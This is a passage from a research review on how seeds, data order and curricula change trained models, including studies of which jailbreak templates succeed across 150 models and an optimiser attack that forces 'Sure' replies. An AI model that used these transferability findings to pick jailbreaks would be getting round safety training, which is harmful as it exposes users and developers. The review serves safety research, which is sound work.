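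This result comes from an unusual task. Almost any fixed order of numbers on a circle contains some periodic pattern that helps with modular addition, and LeDoux notes that other subjects may not have this property. He ran the reshuffled version with only one seed. On an easier version, with a modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, fixed orders were only about 20% faster. Developers train language models on most pretraining text a few times at most, so they could not repeat one order hundreds of times in this way. The experiment shows that order can carry information, but gives little evidence of how often it does in ordinary training.

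### How small differences grow

The gaps so far have been small and have come from a known cause, but training can also turn a small gap into a large one. Suppose the losses in the one-weight example are replaced with $(\theta^2-1)^2$, which is lowest at both −1 and 1 and has a hump between them. One model starts at 0.005 and another at −0.005, so they are 0.01 apart, like the two orders earlier. After 20 plain steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the first is very close to 1 and the second is very close to −1. Both have almost no loss, but they are now about 2 apart.

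The two low regions are loss basins. More generally, two networks lie in the same basin if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Researchers test this by mixing the two sets of weights in every proportion and measuring the loss of each mixture. The barrier is the largest amount by which that loss exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two networks' own losses:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1} \; L(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')$$

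For the weights −1 and 1 the barrier is 1, which is the loss at the midpoint, 0.

Kwok and colleagues used barriers to quantify the butterfly effect, in which copies of a network diverge after a small change to one of them. They either added random noise to that copy's weights or moved the weights along the gradient of one extra batch, scaling each change relative to the size of the network's starting weights. They also measured the distance between the final weights and the similarity of the networks' internal activations.

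They also recomputed the barriers after matching the networks' neurons. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change a network's behaviour, so two networks can be far apart in weight space and still be equivalent. Matching did not lower the barriers, and the activations differed too. That suggests the networks had learned to process images differently, although a better matching method might have found an equivalence.

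In an image classifier, the chaotic phase was short. A perturbation that produced a large barrier when applied at the start of training had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through. By the halfway point, a perturbation had to be about 10% as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the early instability.

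The gap in the one-weight example at first grows exponentially, by about 40% a step. Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in either the distances or the barriers, so the example is too simple in this respect. It is still unclear what causes the growth they did find.

LeDoux's experiment also points to an early sensitive period, since the network settled on its basic frequency within three passes. But he suspects that each feature has its own sensitive period, which starts when the feature begins to form. If so, a behaviour that first appears in post-training could be sensitive to the order of the post-training data, long after the rest of the model has settled. His network learned only one kind of feature, so the experiment could not test this.

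Starting from a pretrained model does not guarantee stability either. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT, an older language model, the checkpoint with the most pretraining produced the largest barriers on two of their language tasks. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems. They suspect the models had fitted their pretraining data too closely, but did not establish the cause.

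In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between two sets of weights also had little or no relation to the barrier between them. The bracket predicts a gap in weights, so a small predicted gap need not mean a small difference in behaviour.

### What convexity would change

A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so it has no barriers. If it also curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere, it has exactly one minimum, and small differences between models shrink. With B's loss from the first example, each step on B multiplies the distance between two models by 0.9, so a gap of 0.01 would fall to about 0.00005 after 50 steps.

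Order would still affect the model slightly if the learning rate never fell. Suppose the one-weight model alternates between A and B forever. With plain steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the weight settles at 0.526 after each step on B and 0.474 after each step on A, although the combined loss is lowest at 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, the two values are 0.5025 and 0.4975. *Randomised Splitting Methods and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Shaw and Whalley, 2025) analyses this leftover error for strongly convex losses in general. Its size depends on how the batches are shuffled, and a suitably decreasing learning rate removes it.

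The order of whole training stages would still matter if the loss were convex. If a developer trained the one-weight model on A until it stopped improving and then did the same with B, the weight would end at 1. The opposite order would leave it at 0. The loss in each stage is convex, but the two stages have different minima, and nothing in the second stage's loss keeps the weight near the first minimum. Convexity would therefore remove most of the run-to-run variation from shuffling, but reversing the stages would still systematically shift the final weight by the distance between the two minima.

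## How much do seeds and curricula change what a model can do?

Two models can have different weights and still be equally capable, so researchers have to test finished models to measure how much seeds and curricula affect ability. The first large experiments used BERT, which is small enough to fine-tune hundreds of times.

### Fine-tuning the same model again and again

To fine-tune BERT for a classification task, developers add a small final layer with random starting weights and train the whole network on labelled examples. The seed sets that layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) gave each its own seed and ran every combination. They used 25 seeds of each kind on three small datasets and 15 of each on a larger one, for a total of 2,100 runs. The new layer held only 2,048 of the model's 340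 million weights.

Starting weights and data order mattered about equally. On the MRPC paraphrase task, scored from 0 to 1, the standard deviation over all runs was 0.061. Fixing the seed for either one barely reduced it, to 0.058 or 0.059. If the two seeds' effects on the score had simply added together, fixing one would have reduced the standard deviation to about 0.043. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from particular combinations of seeds, so a data order that works well with one set of starting weights may work badly with another.

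Part of this spread came from failed runs. On the three small datasets, some runs did little better than always guessing the most common label. On the larger dataset, with 67,000 training examples, the standard deviation was only 0.0028.

Some seeds were also better than others on average. One set of starting weights came first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last, which is unlikely to be luck. Dodge and colleagues found significant differences between the best and worst seeds on each task, but they chose those seeds using the same results, which makes a significant difference more likely.

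The best of hundreds of runs can look very good. The top BERT run on the paraphrase task scored 91.4, above the 90.9 published for RoBERTa, a newer model. On a small entailment task, the best run beat earlier published BERT results by about seven points, although only the seed had changed.

But that entailment task had only 277 validation questions, so a single answer moved the score by more than a third of a point. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this kind of noise from real differences between models. It fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task and estimated how much the scores would still vary if the test set were unlimited. The standard deviation fell from 0.80 to 0.21 percentage points for the smaller size, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger. Dodge and colleagues used the larger size, so most of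 the spread they found on this task is probably real. With the smaller size, choosing a seed by its validation score gained almost nothing, since the top 15% of runs by that score beat the average by 0.09 points on the test set.

### Same score, different rule

Models with very similar scores may still have learned different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They again varied only the final layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. On new examples from the same source, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models gave the same answer 93% of the time on average.

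They then used a second test, HANS, to find out whether the models relied on a shortcut: treating one sentence as implying another whenever their words match. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would have given 50%, so even the best models had not mastered the grammar, and the models differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut.

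The models varied little on passive sentences. None of the 100 scored above 4% on these examples, which required recognizing, for instance, that "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor".

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to understand both results. A training recipe may be underspecified in the sense introduced earlier, so that a new seed changes which of many equally good models it returns. The paper contrasts this with a structural conflict, where a shortcut improves performance on the training distribution. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Every well-trained model should learn a shortcut like that, so retraining with a new seed would not help.

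By this test, the sentence swaps are underspecified but the passives are not, because all 100 runs share whatever makes BERT get the passives wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in several other fields. They trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs, changing only the random starting weights in fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of those images did not easily explain the difference. A hospital with that camera could have received a better or worse model by chance, and could not have used the standard test to find out which.

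In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the loss basins described earlier to investigate why the runs end up with different rules. They measured the barriers between the models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. Models that behaved alike on HANS usually had little or no barrier between them, while models that behaved differently tended to have a large one.

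The models formed two clusters. Models in the larger cluster tended to use shortcuts that require some information about sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Juneja and colleagues also found clusters that matched different behaviour on a paraphrase task and a grammar task.

On the paraphrase task, shortcut-using models near the boundary between clusters drifted towards the other cluster as training went on, but models deep inside a cluster moved further in. This supports the claims in the 2022 post on path dependence that runs form distinct clusters and that these clusters are stable. But models near the boundary behave in intermediate ways, so the clusters are less clear-cut than in the post's example, where five answers are all "yes" or all "no". Cluster membership partway through training also partly predicted which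 shortcut a finished model would use.

### New pretraining seeds

All of McCoy's models started from the same pretrained BERT. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated the pretraining itself 25 times, with new starting weights and a new shuffle of the data each time. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They then fine-tuned every model five times on each task.

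Two models from the same pretraining run agreed on 93.6% of ordinary MNLI examples, and two from different pretraining runs agreed on 90.1%. On the HANS examples where the shortcuts fail, the figures were 88.3% and 81.9%. Changing the pretraining seed therefore lowered agreement by 3.5 percentage points on familiar data and 6.4 on unfamiliar data, beyond the disagreement caused by fine-tuning.

The pretraining seed also affected gender stereotypes. Sellam and colleagues built systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how strongly the systems' errors and preferences correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. To check whether the pronoun training caused this variation, they trained 25 systems from each of five pretrained models. The average correlation was 0.37 for one pretraining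 seed and 0.57 for another, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the pronoun training.

They also tried to reduce the bias by training the models further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. This lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, and most seeds improved. But the improvement was much smaller than the range between seeds. A researcher who compared one treated model with an untreated model from a different seed could easily have concluded that the treatment did nothing or made the bias worse.

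Unlike BERT, which fills in missing words, the models behind today's assistants predict the next word. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs of such models in *PolyPythias*, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests varied little between seeds.

The individual answers were less alike. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between models trained with different seeds, κ settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions, where chance agreement is about 25%, this means two models choose the same answer roughly 62% of the time. κ had been higher early in training, at about 0.7, but probably only because the untrained models all defaulted to the same wrong answer.

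Two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, finished with unusually low accuracy for their size. In both, the loss had spiked during training. Statistics of their weights, such as overall size and spread, had begun to change in unusual ways long before the test scores fell.

Van der Wal and colleagues could not use weight statistics to spot a bad run early. They needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably. Their predictions from complete runs fitted almost perfectly, but this is not very strong evidence because they had only ten runs at that size, two of them extreme.

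The loss hardly depends on the seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, its standard deviation across seeds is about 0.008. That is roughly 0.2% of the loss of these small models, which is about 3.6 according to the study's formula.

The same study found that models with nearly identical losses had learned different things. It averaged the predictions of models trained with different seeds, which would gain nothing if the models were the same. Averaging three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained on the same data. Varying only the starting weights, or only the data order, gave most of this benefit. One explanation is that the data contains several features useful for the same prediction, and each run happens to learn some of them. The experiment used only 200 million tokens, repeated many times, so the gain may be smaller when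 data is plentiful.

### What every run learns

Despite these differences, there is good evidence that models learn language in much the same way whatever the seed. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 checkpoints. The models' predictions first tracked how common each word is, then how often it follows the word before it, then how often it follows longer and longer sequences. This pattern held for models with up to 12 billion parameters and for two architectures that work quite differently from the transformer, the design behind most language models.

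In one set of runs, Michaelov and colleagues trained each of the three architectures on the same text with six seeds. From the 80th training step onward, any two models' log-probabilities for the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the surrounding text could explain up to 98% of the variation in a model's word predictions.

Models also learn grammar in a regular order. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) tested models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. In one, the model should assign a higher probability to "Galileo had talked to Bell" than to "This car had talked to Bell". The same contrasts were easy or hard for four small models with different seeds throughout most of training. Changing the training text mattered more than changing the seed, but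 this effect also shrank as training continued.

Two models of different sizes agreed on individual sentence pairs with a κ of 0.83, well above the 0.5 in the PolyPythias runs. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this gap. Models can learn grammar from almost any text, but a small model has to guess at many science questions, and two models' guesses will often differ.

These studies can't rule out a large effect of a chosen order, because all the models trained on shuffled text.

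### Planned curricula

A curriculum is a training order meant to improve the model, typically with easy examples before hard ones. The idea is appealing because children hear simple speech before they read complicated writing. In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) trained small models on conversations with children, arranged by the child's age, in reverse order of age, or at random, and found that the order made little difference to the finished models.

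The order of sentences within a conversation did matter, but changing it also changes the examples themselves, because the model then predicts each sentence from a different context.

An, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training in Proof Generation*, rearranged the steps inside each training proof. Models learned best when every step came after the steps it relied on, and the success rate differed by 11% between the best and worst arrangements. In a bad arrangement, the model has to predict a step before seeing the steps that justify it. The effect is large, but it comes from the order of steps within each proof, so it gives little evidence about which proof a model should train on first.

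Curricula do better in ordinary pretraining than the child-speech experiment suggests. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) compared several ways of ordering text by difficulty. Starting with easier text sped up learning in the early and middle parts of training. It could also bring a lasting improvement of up to 3.5% when the curriculum was used only as a warm-up before training on shuffled data.

A developer might instead put the best text at the end of training. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025) explains why this often disappoints. Sorting text from low to high quality clearly beat shuffling when the learning rate was constant. Much of the advantage disappeared under the usual schedule, which lowers the learning rate towards the end, because the model made its smallest updates on the best data.

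The one-weight model from the previous section shows how this happens. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B left the weight at 0.505, slightly nearer to B's minimum than to A's. If the learning rate falls to 0.01 for the second step, the same order leaves the weight at 0.4555, nearer to A's minimum.

The study recovered the benefit by lowering the learning rate less and averaging the last few checkpoints. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, this raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffling. A curriculum can therefore beat shuffling when the most useful data comes while the model can still learn a lot from it, but sorting the data without changing the rest of the training recipe may achieve very little. Gains of one or two percent are small, so developers should repeat both orders with several seeds before relying on them.

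### Where the differences appear

Seeds change average scores much less than they change behaviour on narrower or less familiar tests.

| Models that differ only by seed | Ordinary score | Narrower or less familiar test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fine-tuned BERTs, McCoy and colleagues | 83.6–84.8% on MNLI | 4–76% on sentences such as "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" |
| 50 image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues | Standard deviation of 0.1 points | Standard deviation of 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images |
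| 100 pronoun systems, D'Amour and colleagues | 96.0–96.5% accuracy | Correlation with occupational gender statistics of 0.26–0.51 |

Models trained with different seeds don't always differ much on unfamiliar tests. In the same set of image classifiers, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points when the pictures were too bright, and every BERT model failed on the passive sentences. An unfamiliar test reveals differences only if the training data didn't determine how the model should handle it.

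The run with the best ordinary accuracy isn't reliably the best on unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI, starting from five pretraining runs, and found a rank correlation of 0.07 between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on HANS. The correlation with accuracy on misspelled text was higher, at about 0.4. Scores on most of the unfamiliar tests were also only weakly related to one another, so a run that did well on negation was not reliably better at numerical reasoning. A developer who needs a particular behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, such as refusing a harmful request phrased in a new way, has to test each trained model for that behaviour.

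## Does the same recipe give the same safety behaviour twice?

Chang and colleagues tested one safety behaviour, refusing harmful requests, in 150 models. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on different data recipes. A data recipe is a body of text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. For each of 25 recipes, DataDecide includes three pretraining runs at 1 billion parameters, which differ only in their seed. Chang and colleagues applied the same post-training, SFT with safety examples followed by DPO, twice to each of the 75 base models, with the examples in a different random order each time.

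An automatic judge labelled each model's answers to the jailbreak prompts as refusals or not, giving each model a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates. The researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

### Which jailbreaks work

Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. Using a new pretraining seed lowered this to 0.811, and also changing the data recipe lowered it only to 0.779. The three averages were in this order for all 25 recipes. For one recipe, the researchers also tested models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and a new pretraining seed made a slightly larger difference at those sizes than at 1 billion.

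Many of the prompts place a harmful request inside a template, which is wording that can be reused with other requests. The table shows how well findings about individual prompts and templates carry over from one model to another. A prompt counts as reliable if the model fails to refuse it at least 90% of the time.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | A prompt reliable on one is reliable on the other | A template's lead of 10–20 points over another reverses |
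|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Among pairs of models from the same pretraining run, the most successful of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs. Among pairs from different runs on the same data, it was the same in 27%. A ranking of attacks based on a single model therefore depends partly on that model's pretraining run.

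A correlation of 0.811 is still high, but some agreement is inevitable because nearly all the models refuse the bluntest requests and fail against the strongest templates. To remove this common part, Chang and colleagues took 1,212 prompts that combine the 91 templates with 300 requests. For each model, they estimated and subtracted the general effect of each template and each request, leaving only how the model handles particular combinations. On this measure, models from the same run still correlated at 0.946, but models from different runs on the same data correlated at only 0.421.

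These differences are rarely complete reversals. Between two runs on the same data, only about 0.2% of jailbreak prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked about 7% less often on a model from another run. Retraining with a new seed would be a poor defence, since most strong jailbreaks would still work.

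The profile is nevertheless distinctive enough to identify which run a model came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar profile among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, or 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts.

The runs also seem to differ partly in how strongly a given prompt activates a single direction in the model's internal activations. Earlier research had found that refusal depends partly on this direction. Chang and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt activated it in one model, then replaced that number with the value from a model of another run. This closed about half of the gap between the correlation across runs and the correlation within a run. Giving the values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike. However, the test covered only one data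 recipe, and the same change at another layer had almost no effect.

Earlier work found evidence that models inherit particular errors from their pretraining run. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models, which score answers during RLHF. Given 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest score to different answers more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more and tended to overrate the same answers.

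*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ability. It compared 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. After the same fine-tuning, their accuracy on a new kind of example ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and the pretraining loss did not predict which models would do well. When the researchers fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 data orders each, the order made a large difference only for models near the boundary between generalising and failing.

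### How often a model fails

The data recipe has little effect on which jailbreaks work, but it seems to matter a lot for a model's overall non-refusal rate, averaged over all the jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in this average to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

Both can be true because a correlation ignores differences in the average. Suppose three models have these non-refusal rates on four prompts:

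| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 40% | – |
| B | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 1.0 |
| C | 30% | 10% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 0.6 |

B fails more often than A, but the same prompts are hard or easy for both. C fails as often as A, but on different prompts. Changing the data recipe mainly changes how often a model fails, as between A and B, while a new pretraining run also changes which prompts it fails on, as between A and C. Changing the post-training seed barely affects which prompts are hard, but it still changes the average failure rate.

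After correction for the judge's errors, the averages ranged only from about 25% for the safest recipe to 35% for the least safe. The split into 49%, 32% and 19% is imprecise because there were only 25 recipes, and the data's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%. Scoring with a second automatic judge reversed the order, with 23% for the data recipe and 49% for the pretraining run. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the run accounted for 72% and the data for 12%. It's fairly safe to say that data, run and post-training seed all affect how often a model refuses, but it's unclear from this evidence which matters most for jailbreaks.

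Runs of the same recipe differ enough to mislead someone comparing training data. If a researcher compared two recipes using one model each, the result would contradict the recipes' six-model averages 23% of the time, so a reliable comparison needs several pretraining runs per recipe.

### Running the same seed again

In the experiment described in the opening section, Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the models' jailbreak profiles correlated at only 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds. If the starting weights or the order of the data determined which jailbreaks work, runs with the same seed should have produced very similar models.

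The two reruns correlated at only 0.851 despite using the same hardware as each other, so the original run's different hardware doesn't explain the result. The likely cause is rounding. In short test runs with the same seed, nearly all the blocks of weights differed after one step, by a few millionths of their size. After 100 steps the difference was about 2%. At the end of a full run, the weights of a rerun and the original were 94% as far apart as those of two runs with different seeds. This fits the butterfly-effect experiments described earlier.

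Two further runs separated the starting weights from the data order. One took its starting weights from a first existing run and its data order from a second, and the other did the reverse. After post-training, the correlations were:

- 0.823 for pairs of runs that shared neither;
- 0.822 for pairs that shared only the starting weights;
- 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order.

Runs that shared a training order were therefore not detectably more similar in their weaknesses than runs that didn't. Which jailbreaks work depends heavily on the particular run, but it doesn't seem to depend on the particular shuffle. Rounding alone already produces most of the disagreement between runs, so a new random shuffle adds little. This is consistent with *Pre-training under infinite compute*, where changing only the starting weights or only the order gave nearly the full spread in loss.

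This test could have missed a modest effect of sharing the order. It used only four base models, and leaving out one at a time gives a standard error of about 0.04 for that effect, which is larger than the 0.03 benefit of sharing a seed. The seed benefit may itself be specific to jailbreaks, because on harmless prompts runs with the same seed agreed slightly less than runs with different seeds.

All the orders in this experiment were also random shuffles, so the reruns don't test what happens when a developer deliberately puts one kind of text last. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only the last 1% of pretraining text affected refusals, even though the post-training was identical.

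Post-training is much more repeatable than pretraining. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time from the same base model with the same seed, and the two versions' profiles correlated at 0.9999. Changing the post-training seed made the weights differ about four times as much as repeating the run with the same seed. That seed sets only the order of the examples, so order must cause most of the difference between seeds, unlike in pretraining. A pretrained model is probably stable enough that rounding errors during post-training no longer lead to a very different result.

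In a check on another base model, OLMo 2 1B, the researchers ran DPO from one SFT model with three different shuffles of the preference pairs. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates among the three runs ranged from 2.8 to 7.6 percentage points across seven sources of prompts. When they repeated one shuffle, the rates changed by at most 1.6 points. There was only one repetition, but it suggests that a particular post-training order can reproducibly affect how often a model refuses, even though it barely changes which prompts are hardest.

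### Changing the safety data

The comparison between the effects of run and pretraining data holds only if the post-training data stays the same. For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public datasets. Among the new models, the pretraining run had as large an effect as before. But when they compared models from the same run trained on the old and new safety data, the correlation was only 0.558, while they had predicted a value above 0.811.

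Changing only the safety data altered the profile more than a new pretraining run did with the original safety data. The difference came almost entirely from one source of jailbreak prompts, where the correlation fell to 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the other source. The original safety data had included training examples from the first source, which probably explains much of the drop. The new safety data also roughly halved the average non-refusal rate, from 49% to 25% by the judge's labels.

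The absolute rates should be read with caution because the judge misses many refusals. In a sample from the 150 models, two of the researchers labelled 30% of answers to jailbreaks as non-refusals, and the judge labelled 55%. These errors could also distort the correlations, since models from the same run write similar answers and the judge may make the same mistakes on them. The researchers checked this by labelling 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The correlation was still higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, by 0.156 with the hand labels and 0.203 with the judge's. The 95% interval for the hand-labelled difference was 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

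All the models in the main comparisons came from one family, had at most 1 billion parameters, and were post-trained with the same method, without RL. The effect of a new pretraining run was somewhat smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 300 million, but this is too little evidence to predict how large the effect would be in models hundreds of times larger.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an existing assistant, and this can weaken its refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much the result depends on the seed. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave the models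 440 unsafe instructions and recorded the share that each fulfilled.

This share varied most for the Llama model after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. With 440 instructions, randomness in the answers alone would give a standard deviation of at most about two percentage points, so five equally safe models would typically span less than five points. The nine-point range suggests a real difference between seeds, although it was the largest among many comparisons.

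Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made both open models substantially more harmful in every case, whatever the seed. The seed matters more for smaller effects. For example, the Llama models were more harmful on average when the researchers increased the randomness of their answers, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that someone testing one model per setting could have found the opposite.

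The content of the data had a clearer effect than the seed. Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions left it much less harmful than training it on the datasets' original answers. The experiments used compressed models and updated only a small set of added weights, so results might vary more or less with full fine-tuning.

### Biases in judgement

Dispositions include cognitive biases as well as responses to harmful requests. For example, people often prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent, and language models can show the same bias. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 such biases. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination.

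The biases varied moderately between seeds, slightly more than scores on a knowledge test. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one. Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models either by base model or by instruction data to find out what their overall bias patterns depended on. They scored each grouping by how much closer models were to their own group than to the other, where 0 means no separation and 1 is the maximum. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Grouping by base model also separated the models better among fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had made.

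The base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data, but even 0.104 is a weak separation. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and pretraining data as well as in their seeds, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a particular pretraining run from the effect of its recipe. Chang and colleagues could make that distinction for refusals.

### Fairness and the last batches

The MultiBERTs experiments showed that a new pretraining seed can change how strongly a model relies on gender stereotypes. In much smaller networks, the order of the data can have an even more direct effect on bias. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers with a single hidden layer of 64 neurons to predict whether a person has a high income. They measured unfairness as the average gap between men and women in two rates: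 how often the classifier correctly predicts a high income, and how often it wrongly predicts one.

Researchers trained 50 networks with the same data order but different starting weights, and another 50 with the same starting weights but different data orders. Each network made 300 passes through the data, which was reshuffled for every pass, and its unfairness rose and fell from one pass to the next. These changes correlated at about 0.94 among networks that shared a data order, but at about 0.04 among those that shared only their starting weights.

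This is almost the opposite of what Chang and colleagues found for pretraining. The results probably differ because of how long a batch's effect lasts. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints with different histories and trained them all on the same sequence of batches. Within one pass, the checkpoints had become nearly equally unfair. The last batches had the most influence, much as in the one-weight example that kept alternating between two sources. The jailbreak profiles, in contrast, came from models that had completed pretraining and then a long post-training stage, so the last pretraining batches were far from the last thing they learned.

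The fairness score is also sensitive because it depends on a small group. Women with high incomes were the rarest group in the data, and the classifier's predictions for them changed about twice as often as for any other group. Overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

Ganesh and colleagues then chose an order deliberately. They gave trained networks one more pass through the same data, arranged so that the final batches contained equal numbers of women with high and low incomes and the leftover examples came first. This pass reduced unfairness about as much as established methods for correcting bias, with little effect on overall accuracy. An order that ended with too few high-income women made the networks less fair than ordinary training did. These are systematic order effects, since the networks saw the same examples in each case. The equivalent for refusals would be to move the safety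 examples to the end of training, which none of these seed experiments tried.

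## Does it matter when safety data arrives in pretraining?

Developers teach most safety behaviour in post-training, but they can also include safety data in the pretraining data. Korbak and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). Their models, with about 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text when human preferences shaped pretraining than when they shaped only fine-tuning. This is a reason to include safety data in pretraining, but it doesn't show when during pretraining developers should add it.

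### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They made safety data out of harmful web text. They rewrote some pages to keep the facts but explain the danger, and turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. For one set of models, they also inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text.

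One model trained on this data from the start. Two others began with safe text alone, one for the first 20% of the run and the other for the first 60%, before the safety data was added. A fourth trained on safe text throughout.

The warning tag allows a second way of generating text. In ordinary sampling, the model picks each token at random from the ten most likely. A method called SafeBeam instead keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half with the highest predicted probability that the warning tag comes next.

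Sam and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that a model complies with. They measured it after pretraining, then after instruction tuning that included some safety examples, and finally after fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems.

| Model tested | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
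| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |

The best start time therefore depends on how the model generates text. Training on safe text alone gave the least safe base model under ordinary sampling, which fits earlier evidence that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to recognise it.

SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the model's predictions of the tag, and a model that has seen tags throughout pretraining has had more training in predicting them. Sam and colleagues found support for this when they trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to tell safe from unsafe web text using only the last layer's activations. The earlier the safety data had started, the better the probes did, slightly without tags and more clearly with them. But under ordinary sampling, the model with the clearest internal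 separation was not the safest, so a clearer separation doesn't guarantee more refusals.

Even with SafeBeam, the earliest start was not always best. In one attack, an optimiser searches for a string of tokens that makes the model begin its answer with "Sure". Against this attack, the 20% and 60% starts were much more robust with SafeBeam than the 0% start or the safe-only run. With ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference.

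Early safety data did not make the models overcautious under ordinary sampling. The models whose safety data started at 0% or 20% of the way through pretraining complied with harmless requests slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, models with earlier starts refused slightly more harmless requests, though more of their remaining answers were helpful. Average scores on ability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the 0% start scored highest.

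### When an earlier start also means more data

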